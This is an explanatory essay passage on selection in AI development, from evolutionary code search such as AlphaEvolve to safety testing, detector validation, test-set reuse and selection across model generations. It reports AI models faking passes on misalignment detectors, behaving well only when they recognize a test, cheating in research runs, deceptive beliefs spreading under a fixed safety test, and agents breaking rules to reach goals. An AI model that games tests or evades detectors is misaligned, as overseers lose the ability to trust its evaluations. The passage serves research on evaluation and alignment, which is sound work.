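*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the best upper limit on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices must grow with *n*. The new limit is about *n* to the power 2.371177. AlphaEvolve helped by designing a better optimization algorithm for an existing method.

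A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, evolves proofs instead of programs. Its agents edit proof outlines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and other agents judge which outlines look promising enough to develop. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

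### Repeated rounds against independent samples

These achievements don't show that evolutionary search was necessary. The language model might have written equally good programs if someone had asked it the same question often enough and kept the best reply.

The changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix program took 15 mutations, which is one reason to expect evolution to matter. If each mutation had an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing in any proposal, making them one after another would take about 150 proposals, while making them all at once would take about 10¹⁵. But a language model can rewrite a whole program at once with parts that fit together, so the changes it proposes are not independent.

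Google DeepMind compared AlphaEvolve with a version that always showed the model the same initial program. With the same computing budget, the full system did better on matrix multiplication and on the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. *CodeEvolve* (2025) ran a similar comparison for an openly available system. On the task of packing 32 circles into a square, only its full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, a simpler form of evolution caught up but needed more than twice as many evaluations.

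Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made the most direct comparison between evolutionary search and a filter. They tested two simple methods. The first, the filter, draws independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second works in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE, a system built for data science competitions. The table shows how often each simple method did at least as well as these systems.

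| Tasks | Evolutionary system | Budget for each method | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Hard scheduling and planning problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Data science competitions | AIDE | 24 hours per competition | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The batches did better than independent samples on two of the three sets of tasks, so seeing earlier programs seems to help. Choosing them by score seems to matter less, at least with these budgets. The evidence is limited because the high cost allowed only one run of ShinkaEvolve per mathematical problem.

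The filter probably does so well because it selects from a language model's outputs rather than from random text. Good programs are common enough among those outputs that a few dozen or a few hundred draws will include some. The programs also do much of the searching themselves. Many start from a rough arrangement of circles, for example, and improve it step by step before returning an answer. Filtering such programs therefore involves a lot of cumulative search, all of it inside the individual candidates.

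A filter should do worse when a solution has to extend an elaborate earlier one. Mathematicians already knew how to make 592 spheres touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593. Both simple methods reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models tend not to build on known arrangements in their first answers. But ShinkaEvolve, which also evolves its programs, reached 402, so AlphaEvolve's advantage may have come from a larger budget or more expert knowledge in its instructions.

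Expert knowledge can make a large difference. ShinkaEvolve matched a record for packing circles in all three runs when its instructions included expert hints, and in one of three without them. Changing the search space helped even more. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482.

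More rounds can also add almost nothing when the model has no better changes left to propose. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a task of predicting molecular properties, on which the initial program scored 0.791. Using only the language model's internal knowledge, evolution reached 0.797 in its first generation and never improved on that. When the system could also search for outside research, it reached 0.815 in the fifth generation.

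Noisy scores are a problem for both filters and evolution. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design procedures for solving competition mathematics problems with a small language model. All the systems chose procedures that had scored well in testing mostly by luck, and the chosen procedures' accuracy fell by more than ten points on new problems. Asking the small model several times and taking the most common answer worked better. When the researchers retested the top fifth of the independently sampled procedures before choosing one, the filter's choice was about as good as a vote among ten answers.

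A budget of $20 may be too small for evolution's advantage to appear, since that advantage should grow with the number of improvements that have to build on one another. Gideoni and colleagues point to AlphaProof Nexus, where experiments cost hundreds of dollars each and a very simple evolutionary method was still competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs. This suggests that a more elaborate method adds little even with larger budgets. It is weaker evidence about evolution itself, because the simple method also built on its earlier attempts.

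## When a test of trained models becomes part of training

Before developers release a model, they usually test it for dangerous flaws, such as a willingness to deceive users. If they discard a model that fails and start an unrelated training run, the test is a filter. If they use the result to decide how to train the next model, then by Neander's criterion the test becomes part of cumulative selection, because it changes what later runs are likely to produce. A passing result is much easier to interpret when the test is only a filter.

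### Discarding the models that fail

Suppose one training run in five produces a flawed model, and a test catches 90 percent of flawed models and passes 95 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed and 20 of those pass, along with 760 of the 800 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 2.6 percent chance (20 in 780) of being flawed.

A developer who keeps starting independent runs until a model passes gets the same 2.6 percent. Each run is a new draw from the same distribution, so retrying doesn't make a pass less trustworthy.

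This calculation assumes that the developer knows how often runs go wrong. If a fault in the training data makes every model flawed, ten tries will still produce at least one pass about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the setup has such a fault, and that otherwise one run in five is flawed as before. A model that passes on the first try then has a 3.9 percent chance of being flawed. If the first pass comes on the fourth try, the chance is 51 percent, because three failures in a row are nearly 70 times as likely with the faulty setup. So anyone judging a pass needs to know how many models failed before it.

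### Validating and training against a detector

In the 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott argues that it matters a great deal whether a test stays outside training. In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, nine in ten of which produce *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. A detector passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, that model has an even chance of being aligned, since 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of every 100 would pass.

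Suppose the developer now adds a penalty for failing the detector to the training loss. MacDermott assumes that a small change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass while it stays misaligned. Gradient descent will then probably make that change instead of removing the misalignment. The developer learns nothing from a pass, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10 percent. MacDermott admits that this is a guess about how training would respond, whereas the even chance in the first case follows from the assumptions.

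In an analogy from the essay, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first one who can, and that person probably speaks French. Bob puts the same sentence on a poster advertising the prize, so the first person to claim the money may have looked up the translation.

MacDermott concedes that developers don't try ideas at random. They use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. But MacDermott thinks this is still much closer to random retries than gradient descent is, and that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice.

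If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this limit. A commenter also doubted that the ideas would succeed or fail independently, since alignment may be easy enough that many of them work or so hard that almost none do. Repeated failures would then make every remaining idea on the list less likely to work, as in the example of the faulty training data.

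The most detailed objection is a response essay, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*. It starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of sound after a pass = odds of sound before the test × (pass rate of sound models / pass rate of flawed models)

In the example with one flawed run in five, the odds that a model is sound are 4 to 1 before the test. Sound models pass 9.5 times as often as flawed ones, so the odds after a pass are 38 to 1. Training against the test may reduce this ratio, but it may also improve the odds before the test, and the odds after a pass depend only on the product of the two. The table assumes throughout that 95 percent of sound models pass.

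| Use of the test | Flawed before the test | Flawed models that pass | Flawed among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 20% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Training hides every flaw | 20% | 100% | 20.8% |
| Training removes most flaws and hides the rest | 2% | 100% | 2.1% |

The last row is slightly better than the filter, even though the test has become useless for telling models apart. Training against the test can therefore be the right choice, but if that training hides every remaining flaw, it has to reduce the share of flawed models from 20 percent to below 2.4 percent to match the filter. The second and third rows would produce almost identical results on this test, so the developer would need another test, kept out of training, to check whether that reduction had happened.

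The response also notes that if a training run costs $10 billion, a company might discard a few models but not a hundred. It recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, rather than retrying at random. It also suggests testing early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake a pass. Learning from throwaway runs is cumulative selection among ideas, so it should find good ones faster, but it also gives the developer more chances to fit the test's mistakes.

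Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly predicts that iterating or training against a detector will be more useful the more robust the detector is. Conversely, it warns that someone who searches hard enough for bad behaviour may be able to make any model look misaligned.

### How often a test set can be reused

Statisticians have long studied how much harm comes from using test results to guide later attempts. Researchers keep a *held-out set* of data away from training to measure how well a model does on new examples. If they then use those measurements to choose their next model, the set is no longer independent of that model.

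There is little danger if the researchers choose all their models before seeing any results. By a standard bound that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point, the chance that any of *k* scores is off by more than *ε* on a test of *n* questions is at most

2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 10,000 questions, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. At the same confidence, the margin that covers all the scores at once is 2.3 points for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. The number of models matters only through its logarithm, as it does for any filter.

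Even one choice based on earlier results can change this. Suppose the 10,000 questions have yes-or-no answers, and a researcher has 1,000 indicators that are coin flips. The best one will seem to be right about 51.6 percent of the time. If the researcher keeps all the indicators that scored above 50 percent and predicts by majority vote among them, the vote will seem to be about 57 percent accurate on the same questions. With 10,000 indicators, the vote reaches about 71 percent and the best single indicator only 51.9 percent. On new questions, all of these predictions are right half the time. Statisticians call a closely related mistake Freedman's paradox.

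In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how many *adaptive* queries, each chosen in light of earlier answers, a dataset can support. If the researcher receives exact averages, the number that is safe in the worst case grows only in proportion to the dataset's size, *n*. Adding random noise to each answer raises this growth to roughly *n*², and under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient method can do much better. These results describe growth and don't give a usable limit for an ordinary benchmark. For answers accurate to within one percentage point, the formula for the noisy method multiplies the required number of benchmark questions by 100,000.

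A simpler bound depends on how much the researcher learns. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that if all the earlier results fit into *k* bits, they can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next steps. The risk of a misleading result is then at most 2ᵏ times the risk for a step chosen in advance.

The bound explains why simple retries do limited harm. If a developer stops at the first pass and learns only that each earlier model failed, they could have written down all ten training plans beforehand, so ten tries raise the risk of a false pass at most tenfold. In the example with the faulty setup, the risk rose from 10 to 65 percent. If the developer also reads every failed answer, they may learn thousands of bits, and the bound no longer limits the risk.

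Two methods let researchers reuse a test set more times by revealing less about it. *Thresholdout*, from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the researcher learns little more than that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added, which counts toward a fixed limit on such answers. The number of safe queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the researcher rarely overfits.

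The other method is the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use a version of the test that reports only whether a model has set a new record. With 50 models and 5,000 questions, the first seven records can fall in about 14 million patterns, so identifying one takes about 24 bits. The guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh.

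These protections weaken if a test has many criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks whose users can weight the criteria as they like, so many different models can count as the best. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of models. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of the number of models.

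Allouah and Duchi also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. When they received feedback on each task separately, their final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95 percent of trials. When they received feedback only on the overall score, this happened in 49 percent of trials. They did not determine how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

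All of these results compare a test score with the score on new questions of the same kind, so they cover errors that come from the particular questions in the test. They don't cover a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, because that model will also do well on new test questions. MacDermott's remark that validation causes little overfitting in practice is therefore reassuring about errors from the choice of questions, but not about models that recognize tests.

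### What repeated use has done to benchmarks

Researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years, with much less overfitting than the worst case allows. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited the public rankings of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, as clear evidence of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later compared the public and final rankings of over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

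Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 percent on the new ImageNet one. But the ranking of the models stayed the same, and most of the drop seems to have come from differences between the old and new images.

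Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect of breaking the rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, choosing settings such as the learning rate either by test score or by score on separate validation data. Choosing by test score inflated the results, but usually by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data happened to be split. The rankings barely changed when they chose every model's settings by test score.

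A small effect is unsurprising here, because each choice was among 30 settings drawn at random, which makes it a filter of about 5 bits. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a developer who studies the results and designs new settings to improve them.

Similarity between models is one of several possible reasons benchmarks have held up even though researchers learn from earlier results. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Testing a thousand similar models gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

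Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are easy to describe. They had AI agents develop models using a validation set, then gave new agents the training data and a summary of the method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The new agents largely matched the original results, which means that little of the success depended on details of the validation set. Agents that were told only whether each model set a new record did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

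When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score no matter what, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when new agents worked from short summaries.

Some recent language models show larger distortions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 percent of a set of programming tasks but only 62.5 percent of modified versions. It also reports that some base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers. Here the test leaked into the training data, and limits on feedback can't prevent that.

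There is less evidence about safety tests, but one study used them directly as a target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. The agents could see how earlier methods had scored and build on those methods, but could not see the test questions. For each of ten problems, they tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once without reducing the model's general abilities.

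The top method for every problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Because Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to decide which method to study further, they tested the chosen method with separate conversational audits, where it beat the untrained model in nearly every case. The researchers also detected and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs.

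This is evidence against a general rule that safety tests must stay out of training. But the models in the main experiments had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and researchers already knew how to measure the problems. The agents also reduced the ten problems in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, though in those runs they were directly optimizing the audit scores. A more capable model could have more ways to pass a test without changing its behaviour elsewhere, which is what worries MacDermott.

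Chen and colleagues also warn that the winner's score is too high because they picked it from about 150 noisy scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this problem the *winner's curse*. It recommends estimating how the whole procedure for choosing a winner performs on new data, instead of reporting the winner's score.

### Selection across model generations

Even if a developer never trains on a test, its results can influence later models through people's decisions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism. It compares the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. These choices affect which models people use, copy or ban.

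Customers' choices alone carry little information. If customers pick the best of ten rival models in every generation, their choices supply about 3.3 bits per generation, or less than 17 bits over five. Developers learn much more from complaints and records of use, and they can change many things at once in response. In Harris's (2026) model of AI evolution, systems likewise design their successors deliberately, whereas DNA mutations are random. The number of generations is therefore a poor guide to how fast a trait could change.

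Users can also shape later models by deciding which outputs to keep or share. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that if developers train the next model on those outputs, the users' choices act as a reward that nobody designed. Any bias in these choices could build up over generations of models and work against the safety training.

A small experiment shows why it matters whether each round of training builds on the previous one. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models that learn from their own outputs. Training a model once on 20 safe answers from its original version did not make it progressively more misaligned. Misalignment grew when the model being trained also served as its own teacher, so that each round started from the last. Standard tests of general ability might not detect the change.

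A test's accuracy can also change during training, so a test that catches 90 percent of flawed models today may catch a different share later. *Value dynamics* describes experiments in which a judge selects a model's training examples. The judge's rate of agreement depends on the candidates it is given, and training keeps changing those candidates. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this was enough to send some runs up and others down.

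*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection by a fixed safety test over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. A "deceptive" belief scores well but does harm. In the simplest version, with no correlation between score and value, deceptive beliefs rise from a quarter of the total to about 35 percent. With a perfect correlation, there are none at the end.

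In another version, 10 percent of beliefs come from a deceptive group at the start, and 32 percent are deceptive at the end. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the second also includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from other groups.

Both versions copy models exactly, so even over many generations they only filter the beliefs present at the start. This may be why stronger selection made the simplest version settle faster but hardly changed where it ended up. Eicher then added mutation and found that deception fell significantly only when the test also changed over time and became better at measuring true value. The simulation shows how a fixed test could favour deceptive models, but its numbers are assumed rather than measured from real models.

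Data on real models show no steady trend. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an agent breaks rules to reach a goal. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, most in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points). If developers and customers are selecting for this kind of safety, that selection did not produce consistent improvement. But one comparison per family is too little data to show whether the selection is weak or whether it favours other qualities, such as getting the task done.
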